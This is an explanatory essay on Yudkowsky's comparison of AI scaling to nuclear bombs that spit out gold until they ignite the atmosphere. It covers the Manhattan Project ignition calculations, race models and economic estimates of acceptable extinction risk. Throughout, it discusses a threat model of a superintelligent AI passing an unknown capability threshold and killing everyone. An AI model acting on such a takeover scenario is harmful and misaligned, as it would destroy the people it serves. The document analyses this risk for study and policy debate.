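# Yudkowsky's comparison of AI to nuclear weapons that spit out gold until they ignite the atmosphere

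## The comparison in brief, and the wartime fear it borrows

In February 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky compared building ever larger AI systems to building nuclear weapons that spit out gold. Each bigger bomb spits out more gold, until one is big enough to ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and nobody can calculate in advance how big that is. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has argued since the 2000s that AI much smarter than people could wipe them out. His comparison contains a claim about incentives, that builders keep going because each step is profitable, and a claim about a threshold, that a fatal one exists and nobody knows where it is.

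A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. A developer is a company or state that trains the most capable models. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every mental task. In the comparison, a bigger training run corresponds to a bigger bomb, and the threshold is the level of capability at which an AI system would kill everyone.

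The fear of igniting the atmosphere comes from a real episode. In the 1940s, physicists worried that a nuclear bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction that would spread through the air, but they ruled it out by calculation. Yudkowsky's version has no such calculation, so the outcome of the original episode may be less reassuring about AI.

### Teller's question

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, which would run on fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon that would use fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the stars. The heat of a fission bomb would ignite a vessel of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. This raised the question of whether a bomb might also ignite the air, which is mostly nitrogen, because two nitrogen nuclei can release a lot of energy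 when they fuse.

Hans Bethe, who later led the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, described the scene in a 1991 interview, which Horgan transcribes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the laboratory, "got quite excited" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer quickly came to agree with him.

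*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) retells Compton's version, in which Oppenheimer took the train east to talk with him at his vacation home on a lake in Michigan, and they concluded that it would take further experiments to confirm that no runaway could happen. Both versions are recollections from long afterwards, and they disagree on the most important point, which is how soon the physicists could consider the question closed.

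### Heating against cooling

Whether the atmosphere could ignite depends on two competing rates. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very hard, and for that the air must be extremely hot. If a bomb heated a ball of air enough, some nuclei would fuse, and the fragments would carry off the energy of the reaction. Their collisions would keep the ball hot and heat the cold air around it. If nothing else happened, the reaction would spread.

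But air that hot separates into bare nuclei and free electrons. The fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which emit it as X-rays when they swerve past other nuclei. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Ordinary air is transparent enough to these X-rays that they escape and carry the energy away.

So the reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than radiation cools it. One can write the contest as a ratio:

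safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

Both rates change with temperature, so the ratio has to be checked at every temperature. If it drops below one somewhere, the air has an ignition point, and a bomb that heated enough air past that point might start an unstoppable reaction. If it stays above one everywhere, the hot region cools, which slows fusion until the reaction dies out.

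Many scientists wrote to Bethe asking why the sea could not burn as stars do. Bethe (1946) answered in the March issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A star stays hot because radiation has great difficulty getting out, whereas a bomb heats a tiny volume that loses its heat to the cold surroundings almost at once. He estimated that the air or water around a bomb reaches roughly a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. He calculated that even at 20 million degrees, the energy from the most likely reactions would be smaller than the radiation losses by a factor of at least 10^26.

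Bethe also answered the objection that this reasoning stretched known physics too far. He argued that the particles involved were slower than those physicists routinely handled in laboratories, and that theory had proved reliable when extended to lower energies; surprises would come at higher ones. The worst possibility he could think of was a resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. Even with the strongest resonance possible, his estimate fell many powers of ten short of a chain reaction. He added that any much-improved bomb would need its own detailed check before a test.

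### The Los Alamos report of 1946

The fullest treatment of the question is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dated August 1946. The first atomic bomb test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico thirteen months earlier, on 16 July 1945, so the report can't have been used to clear the test.

It is harder to establish which calculations the physicists had before Trinity. Bethe checked the problem in 1942, and he recalled that Teller then assigned Konopinski to it at Los Alamos. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943. The reasoning was probably much like that of LA-602, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke hold that the physicists could not strictly have called ignition impossible in 1945. Bethe insisted in 1991 that its impossibility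 had been "absolutely clear" before the test.

In LA-602 the three men adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure of a number. They assumed that every fusion of two nitrogen nuclei releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of an especially energetic reaction that turns the pair into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). For the chance of fusion they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, as though every sufficiently hard collision produced a reaction. A barn is 10^-24 square centimetres, the unit physicists use for the size of the target one nucleus presents to another. The measured reactions of neutrons with nitrogen, by comparison, peaked at around an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that all the fusion energy goes to the nuclei first, which leaves the electrons cooler, so they radiate less.

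Even so, losses exceed gains at every temperature. The margin is enormous at low temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter. According to the abstract, which Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, the safety factor reaches a low of "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". The three physicists called this disquieting.

The margin of 1.6 is safer than it sounds because it applies at 10 MeV, a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. By Bethe's estimate, that is some hundred thousand times hotter than the air around a bomb. The 1.6 also already includes all the exaggerations of the danger. Real fusion would be slower, so the real ratio would be higher.

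The reaction would also have to start in a large volume of air. Its alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so a much smaller hot region would lose its energy before the reaction could sustain itself. A sphere of that radius holds nearly 800,000 cubic metres of air. Heating all of it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most 1 percent would. The Trinity bomb released about 20 kilotons, the energy from fissioning roughly one kilogram, so it was too small by a factor of something like a hundred million.

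They did think a hydrogen bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would go straight into radiation. This mattered because Teller wanted to build one. But a weapon able to heat that much air would have a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres, and even then another effect would cool the fireball. In a fireball that large, escaping X-rays collide with hot electrons and take energy from them (the inverse Compton effect, named after the same Arthur Compton). The larger the burning region, the more energy it loses this way. A huge fireball also couldn't stay hot by trapping its own radiation, as a star does, because filling that much space with radiation at the required temperature would take many powers of ten more energy than the fusion could supply.

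They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, but saw a "distant possibility" that some less simple mode of burning could keep itself going. They also warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through ground shock and radioactive contamination. They wanted more work on the subject, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

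Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists measured these fusion reactions in the 1950s with an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory built for the purpose. They report that Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists involved, later noted that nobody had told them directly what the data were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Wiescher told Advanced Science News for *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* that people during the early tests "just did not know how reliable their models and assumptions were", though in hindsight he rates the models as pretty good.

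### The disputed "three in a million"

Popular accounts often put the wartime risk at three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton had decided not to proceed if the chance of vaporising the earth was above approximately three in one million, and that the calculation then "proved the figures slightly less". So the number was originally a limit for going ahead, and even that rests on one journalist's report of a conversation about events 17 years earlier. The number has also changed in retelling, with Horgan giving it as one in three million.

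In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the sea. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and later added that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones.

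Bethe has the stronger case, at least about the number, because LA-602 gives no odds. It calculates the ratio of the cooling rate to the heating rate, and if the physics is right, a ratio that stays above one at every temperature means the atmosphere will not ignite. Odds apply only to the chance that the physicists made a mistake or left something out. Asking about that chance is fair, and Compton may have had it in mind, but comparing heating with cooling cannot determine it.

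A letter from Teller to Enrico Fermi is better evidence than Buck's article of how confident the scientists were at the time. Teller wrote it on 31 October 1945, three and a half months after Trinity. He saw "not the remotest possibility" that the planned hydrogen bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then had depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". This remark needs some discounting, since Teller was arguing for the hydrogen bomb, and making the old risk look larger made the new one look smaller. Still, Teller had raised the question himself in 1942, and he did not describe the earlier confidence as complete.

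The mood at the test site was mostly lighthearted. Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, and Bethe, by his own account, worried only that the part that starts the chain reaction would fail and the bomb would fizzle. But when James Conant, one of the bomb project's senior science administrators, saw a much longer and brighter flash than he had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire, as they had been joking it might minutes earlier.

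### Air and oceans ruled out

Dudley had also wanted someone to redo the old calculations on a modern computer, and his article seems to have prompted a study at Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. In *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, Weaver and Wood (1979) went beyond the specific case in LA-602 and worked out the conditions under which a nuclear detonation could travel indefinitely through any layer of fluid on a planet or star. They considered both matter at a temperature similar to that of the radiation and matter much hotter than the radiation. Neither the Earth's air nor its oceans meet the conditions, and they concluded that nobody could make either detonate in this way "under any circumstances".

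They also calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium, the easiest fuel in seawater to burn, could sustain a detonation if a bomb of 20 million megatons started it. Real oceans contain about one part deuterium in 6,000. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons.

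## What Yudkowsky said in 2023

Yudkowsky made the comparison in the 20 February 2023 episode of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT less than three months earlier, and the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, wanted to know what it might lead to. They had planned to finish by discussing how AI and cryptocurrency would affect each other, but by the time they got there, Adams said it all felt kind of pointless.

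### From a rocket to a bomb

Late in the conversation Adams asked whether a good outcome was possible and what it would look like. "It looks like me being wrong," Yudkowsky answered. He was sure he was wrong about something, but a good outcome required a mistake that made alignment easier than he thought, and he didn't expect mistakes to go that way. People who build a rocket for the first time will get something wrong, he said, but it would be strange if their mistake sent the rocket twice as high on half the fuel.

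Hoffman gave the more likely result, that the rocket blows up. Yudkowsky agreed and added that this one would ignite the atmosphere too. He then backed away from the rocket comparison, since some real rockets blow up and others reach their destinations, and turned to what he called "the analogy I usually use for this". The word "usually" suggests he had used it before.

Yudkowsky needed a comparison in which people can't try again after the first serious failure. Rockets don't quite fit because engineers can learn from the ones that explode. Elsewhere in the episode, he said that people could surely find a way to align a powerful AI if they could keep trying.

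Yudkowsky returned to the Manhattan Project and gave the physicists credit. They had found ignition incredibly unlikely from several angles, gone ahead, and been correct. He refused to put this down to luck, because "the calculations were actually pretty solid". His view is close to Bethe's and a little kinder than Wiescher and Langanke's. The physicists are therefore the good example in his comparison, because they took a possible catastrophe seriously, worked out whether it would happen, and got an answer they could use. He then listed the ways in which AI developers are worse off.

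### Detergent, gold and fire

The first difference is the material. The Manhattan Project had to build reactors to make plutonium, which governments have guarded ever since. Yudkowsky's bombs use laundry detergent, which is sold everywhere and is "not a tightly controlled substance". He first said a billion tons and a few minutes later said a billion pounds, roughly two thousand times less. Either is far more than anyone keeps at home. The comparison fits AI quite well, because in 2023 a company could buy the chips for a training run on the open market but needed many thousands of them to train a leading model.

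The part about control was already only partly true. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. But those rules did not limit how many chips an American company could gather in one place, which is what matters in the comparison.

Unlike real nuclear weapons, which are expensive and produce nothing to sell, Yudkowsky's bombs "spit out gold up until they get large enough" to ignite the atmosphere, so anyone who has built one has a reason to build a larger one. Later in the episode, he imagined a dictator who believed none of the warnings and just wanted the gold. He also said that if the first worrying system did not improve fast enough to kill everyone, developers would build another that was "meant to spit out more gold than that".

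Earlier in the episode, Yudkowsky had described how a lab might ignite the atmosphere. It might attract enough investment to spend ten times as much on chips, find a better algorithm, or finally get last year's algorithm to work properly. The resulting system would pass a critical threshold. His most obvious candidate for that threshold was the ability to write the next AI, because a system better than people at building AIs could start a series of compounding improvements. The size of a bomb therefore corresponds to what the AI can do, and only loosely to the number of chips, since a better algorithm can produce a more capable AI on the same chips.

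When the hosts pressed Yudkowsky on how suddenly the disaster would come, he predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people. He also doubted that people would learn much from a smaller disaster. If robotic cars crashed into each other and killed a hundred thousand people, he argued, it wouldn't look like the fault of general-purpose AI, and the resulting rules might not apply to the systems he worried about.

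The most important part of the comparison for Yudkowsky's argument is that "you can't calculate how large is large enough". The Los Alamos physicists could compare heating with cooling because they knew which processes to count. Yudkowsky described the AI models of 2023 as "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers. Nobody had an equation to predict from the size of a training run whether the resulting system could kill everyone.

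Yudkowsky's last complaint was that a bunch of the CEOs in charge were making fun of the whole idea. The physicists had joked about ignition too, but only after doing calculations. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had already said in February that "caring is easy to fake," because a company can hire a few people, call them its AI safety team, and redefine safety as keeping the AI from saying naughty words. Still, signing such a statement is hard to reconcile with mocking the danger, so his complaint needed at least some rewording after May.

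### Training larger systems, not running ChatGPT

Hoffman then restated the comparison incorrectly. He took ChatGPT itself to be the material, and said that everyone was hammering away at it to get gold out and that the sky would catch fire if people did that too much.

Yudkowsky corrected him at once. People could run ChatGPT any number of times without igniting anything, because it wasn't that smart and "doesn't get smarter every time you run it". The danger lay in the research labs, which were "bringing more metaphorical Plutonium together than ever before". (He had evidently gone off detergent for a moment.)

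The two readings would call for different precautions. Yudkowsky locates the danger in the few places where someone trains a more capable system than anyone has trained before. Customers matter because their money helps pay for that training. If the danger came from use, each use of ChatGPT would add a little harm, as each car trip does, and it would help if people used it less.

Yudkowsky relied on judgement, not calculation, both to say that a threshold exists and to place ChatGPT below it. When Adams asked at the start of the episode how worried people should be about the chatbot, he put the worry at zero. He said users kept finding prompts that drew better answers out of these models. One earlier model, for example, sounded smarter if the user first told it that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky. But each discovery brought only a small gain, and taking over the world would need a very large one.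 Developers had also trained the model mainly to predict the next line of text, so he thought a great hidden ability would probably have shown up in its predictions. This is sensible reasoning from experience, and nothing has happened to contradict it.

The distinction between training a model and running it has also become less clear since then. With o1, in September 2024, OpenAI showed that a finished model can solve harder problems if it computes for longer before answering, so a developer can now get more capability from the same model by spending more on running it. Yudkowsky's remarks partly allowed for this. When he described how quickly Go programs had overtaken the best human players, he pointed out that those programs neither improved themselves nor got smarter as they ran, the way people do over a lifetime. He evidently thought that systems that did would advance even faster.

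### If everyone could calculate the limit

Adams wondered why the world couldn't agree to be careful, as it had avoided destroying itself with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Yudkowsky thought AI was "a lot harder than nuclear weapons", and he used the detergent to explain why. The world would have to stop anyone from collecting a billion pounds of it in one place. That would mean controlling the factories, allowing production only at certain sites, and enforcing these rules on every country.

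Yudkowsky said that if all the scientists calculated how large a heap would ignite the atmosphere, got the same answer and told the politicians, then "maybe, maybe humanity would survive", even though smaller heaps still produced gold. Since nobody can do that calculation for AI, he didn't know how anyone would convince the politicians.

In Yudkowsky's argument, because the threshold is unknown, developers can't tell when to stop and governments have no agreed number to put in a treaty. Anyone who wants to go slightly further can always argue that it is safe. With an agreed number, countries could keep all the gold from smaller bombs and would give up only what was sure to kill them. Yudkowsky asked how the world would ever reach the point where the United States and China had a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if Russia built too large a cluster of AI chips, but he didn't suggest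 a way to get there. The treaty in his example would also have to define "too large", and the signatories would have to agree on a figure without the calculation he thought they needed.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

The detergent resembles an older thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asked what would have happened if releasing the energy of the atom had been simple, a scenario he called "easy nukes". It might have taken only an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, instead of rare material and huge factories. Anyone with a workshop and a motive could have destroyed a city, and no government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

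Bostrom's argument depends on three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary widely: many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal by it.

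Easy nukes are catastrophic because a few people would make them in order to cause destruction. The makers of Yudkowsky's bombs want gold and would be horrified by the fire, but they set it off because they don't know where the limit is. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies with a hidden danger that destroys civilisation by accident, and he discusses the wartime fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere there. Yudkowsky's comparison belongs mostly in that category, with a profit motive added.

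The quantities also differ, which makes Yudkowsky's case look slightly more hopeful in one respect. Inspectors could never watch every workshop that has glass and a battery, but a billion pounds of detergent is hard to hide, and so is a building full of AI chips. The difficulty in his version is getting governments to agree to look for the heap and take it away. Better recipes would weaken this advantage over time, because a smaller heap or building would be enough.

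### Later versions

Yudkowsky used the image again shortly after the episode, in a question-and-answer session with the Bankless audience. This time he was answering Adams, who passed on the complaint that every generation expects the end of the world and that people had once said the same about nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky replied that someone who knew nothing about either technology could only count cases. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for such counts, gives the chance that something will happen next time:

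chance = (times it has happened + 1) ÷ (number of cases + 2)

If nuclear weapons are the only case counted, and they have not destroyed the world, the chance that AI will do so comes to one in three. Adding nine more failed prophecies lowers it to one in twelve. Yudkowsky argued that anyone can keep adding prophecies, down to the neighbour who once said the sky was falling, without learning anything about AI, and that one has to look instead at how the technology and the politics around it work.

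Yudkowsky argued that nuclear war hasn't happened because "nobody profits from setting off small numbers of nuclear weapons", and everyone knows that large numbers would follow. He then returned to his image of weapons made from detergent, where small ones are profitable and nobody knows which one will be too large. This contrasted AI with nuclear deterrence, whereas in the episode he had contrasted it with the wartime calculations. He also said that the image doesn't by itself establish that AI behaves this way past a certain level of capability. He treated that as a scientific question and called his answer "a falsifiable hypothesis", though a test that confirmed it would kill everyone.

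In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage that Transformer's *Book Review* reprints, they replace the bombs with a ladder that competing AI companies climb in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one before: 10 billion dollars, then 50 billion, 250 billion and 1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows how high the ladder goes.

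The ladder version is easier to follow and makes the competition between companies more prominent than the bomb version did. A company that stops climbing gives up the money and dies anyway if a rival goes on. Each new rung also pays at least four times as much as all the earlier ones together. But the ladder version leaves out the contrast with physicists who did their calculations first, and it loses the link between the gold and the fire. In the 2023 version, the same device produces both for the same reason.

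Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the next rung of the ladder may be perfectly safe and bring "fame and riches to whoever takes it first". They claim that if nobody ever stops climbing, "we predictably die". That follows if the ladder has a top and the top is deadly. Transformer's reviewer agrees that the climbing must stop at some point until people know how to make advanced AI safe, but complains that the book does not satisfactorily explain why a superintelligence's goals would necessarily lead to human extermination. The ladder analogy doesn't supply that explanation, because the deadly top rung is one of its assumptions.

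In the book they also propose setting a limit far below any plausible danger, because nobody can calculate where the danger begins. They want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to keep publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques, since it would let developers build more capable AI with the same chips.

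## The incentive claim: would builders go on while each step pays?

Yudkowsky's bombs spit out gold every time except the last. If AI is like that, a developer that goes by its earnings will have the same reason to continue before the fatal training run as before the safe ones, because the last model made money and a bigger one should make more. Most dangerous products get expensive for their makers before they ruin anyone, because victims sue and insurers raise their prices. That might happen with AI too, if it does more and more damage on its way to the threshold. But nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so that harm would never appear in a developer's accounts, and profit alone gives the developer no reason to stop in time.

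### Owners would die too

Extinction would kill a company's shareholders and chief executive too, so even very greedy people should refuse to risk it. This is a good objection if there is only one company, but if the company has rivals, its refusal reduces the risk much less.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the next step carries a 5% risk of killing everyone, and if one company declines to take it, there is a 90% chance that a rival will. Suppose also that repeating a step that someone has already survived adds no danger. Then:

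risk if the company goes ahead = 5%

risk if the company abstains = 0.90 × 5% = 4.5%

If the company abstains, it gives up all the gold and lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. Its owners might refuse a 5% chance of death for any amount of gold and still accept an extra 0.5 percentage points. If every company reasons this way, someone takes the step and everyone faces the full 5%, even if they would all have preferred that nobody took it.

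The result depends heavily on the 90% chance that a rival goes ahead. If that chance were only 20%, abstaining would lower the risk by four percentage points. A leading company's refusal might also frighten its rivals into stopping, which would lower the risk by more than the example suggests.

A company may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If its own step carries a 4% risk and a rival's carries 6%, abstaining leaves a risk of 5.4%, so going ahead looks like the responsible choice. That argument fails if the less careful rival still takes the step afterwards. Every developer can also believe that it is the more careful one.

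*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams and ranges from 0, when they don't mind who wins, to 1, when they find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

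Suppose the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that trims its safety a little gains a better chance of winning, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, the gain and the loss balance at:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

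So teams that would suffer from a disaster themselves may still race towards one. But the formula also gives complete safety when enmity is low. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, there would have to be more than ten teams before any of them cut corners on safety. Enmity is presumably low in ordinary commercial rivalry, since most executives would rather see a competitor succeed than die in a disaster. The model supports Yudkowsky best where rivals fear each other's victory, as hostile states might. It also makes disaster easier to avoid than his comparison does, because a team in the model can make its AI completely safe by being careful enough, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to do.

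Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, saw the danger in the same place in a comment on a 2026 petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Zhao thought that American labs could coordinate, perhaps quite easily, and worried much more about a race with China. Zhao cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent because its scientists had feared igniting the air and tested the bomb anyway. That is unfair to the physicists, who had done their calculations first. But the project is still a discouraging precedent, because it began as a race against Germany and continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the Trinity test.

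Self-interest may do little to restrain builders, even without rivals. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching an advanced AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. He concluded that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A selfish person will die within decades anyway, and so has less future to lose than humanity does.

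Owners might also not believe in the danger. Yudkowsky made this argument in an October 2025 Modern Wisdom interview, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, comparing AI companies to the sellers of cigarettes and leaded petrol, who convinced themselves they were doing no harm. Yet he also put his hopes in leaders' self-interest. He thought they had avoided nuclear war because they knew it would kill them too, and that they might stop AI once they understood that it would also kill them.

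Disbelief in the danger doesn't explain why every developer keeps building. In an interview for *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, published by Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), the economist Charles Jones observed that developers openly acknowledge that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Those who acknowledge this and keep building must think that someone else would do it anyway, or that the rewards are worth the risk.

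### Aaronson, Alexander and the Kelly bet

Much of the gold in the comparison would be real benefits to people, including cures for diseases, so stopping would harm people too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this argument in *Should GPT exist?* on 22 February 2023, two days after the Bankless episode. Aaronson, who was working on AI safety at OpenAI that year, used the example of nuclear power. He wrote that the activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world from a frightening technology, but that by making nuclear power slow and expensive to build, they kept the world burning fossil fuels and helped cause the climate crisis.

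Aaronson did set a limit. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied in March with an essay, *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He agreed about nuclear power and thought technology in general was a great bet. But he argued that building a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything, which a sensible gambler never does, even on a great bet.

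The Kelly criterion, which takes its name from the Bell Labs scientist John Kelly, is a rule for how much of a fortune to stake. On a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it:

fraction to stake = 2 × (chance of winning) − 1

Suppose a gambler stakes everything ten times in a row on a bet that doubles the stake 95% of the time and loses it 5% of the time. On average, their wealth is multiplied by 1.9 per round, or about 613 over all ten, but the chance of still having any money is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The average is high because gamblers who win all ten rounds end up with 1,024 times what they started with, while the rest have nothing.

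The Kelly rule is to stake 90% of the fortune each time. A gambler who follows it and never loses ends up with 613 times the original fortune. A gambler who loses once still ends up with 32 times the original, and the chance of finishing ahead is about 99%. Holding back a tenth each time reduces the winnings but removes nearly all the danger.

Most technologies allow something like this. A reactor accident can ruin a region, but the rest of the world can learn from it and build better reactors. Nobody can keep a tenth of humanity in reserve against a step that would kill everyone.

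Some of Alexander's readers objected that AI research is many small bets, most of which could never hurt anybody. That is true, and a chess program, for example, doesn't put civilisation at risk. But the objection doesn't cover training runs that might cross the threshold, and the Kelly rule can't identify those runs.

More seriously, the rule suits someone who values money by its logarithm, which makes having none infinitely bad. Applied literally to extinction, it would forbid every step with even a tiny chance of extinction, however much harm standing still might do. Aaronson thought standing still was dangerous too. In a March follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and gave similar or better odds that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme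 caution".

### How much risk is the gold worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) tried to estimate how large a loss extinction would be. He assigns death a value of zero instead of minus infinity, and estimates the value of life from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of dying. They value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person.

In Jones's simplest model, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year that people use it. The ratio of growth to risk is ten, so people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If they value consumption by its logarithm, that takes 40 years, during which they become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to five. A year of life is already worth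 more than five times a year's consumption, so they should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how much the answer changes with the risk.

It changes just as much with what economists call risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At 1 (the logarithm), a bigger fortune always adds something worthwhile. At 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life. Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for different kinds of gold:

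| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the two lower rows, even unlimited riches justify only a small risk of extinction. Cures justify a much larger risk because they add years of life, which extinction would take away. Jones leaves out the option of spending money to make AI safer first. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and many people would disagree.

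In his first model, people value their lives more and additional gold less as they get richer, so they should stop at some point even though the next step still pays. Yudkowsky's comparison leaves this effect out. But the result applies to a planner who weighs everyone's life against everyone's income, while a company collects only part of the gold and bears only a tiny part of the loss.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches far higher figures by counting years of life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die without some such breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy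 if:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Even when a 97% risk would be worth taking, people may gain by waiting if safety research lowers the risk over time, although about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. By the formula in Bostrom's appendix, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year justifies waiting a little over nine years and launching when the risk is about 19%. In his analysis, people who care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth are more cautious. His rough advice is to move quickly towards the capability and then be ready to pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the actual system, though he doesn't endorse any particular policy.

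Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today. Anyone who cares whether humanity has a future will accept much less risk than he calculates is acceptable. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree most about which AI would bring the benefits. In Bostrom's paper, the great prize comes from superintelligence itself, while in Yudkowsky's comparison all the gold comes from the smaller bombs, which represent less capable AI. If less capable AI can also produce the cures, even Bostrom's reasoning supports waiting, because he accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from such systems could considerably postpone the best date for launching superintelligence. The welfare objection is therefore strong against banning AI altogether,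 but weaker against stopping at a level that already brings large benefits.

### Revenue, profit and expected profit

By 2026, the gold in Yudkowsky's comparison was easy to see in AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

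Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations that quarter, after a profit in the second quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, and it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. If "each step pays" means that each step leaves the builder with more money, it was false for both companies that summer.

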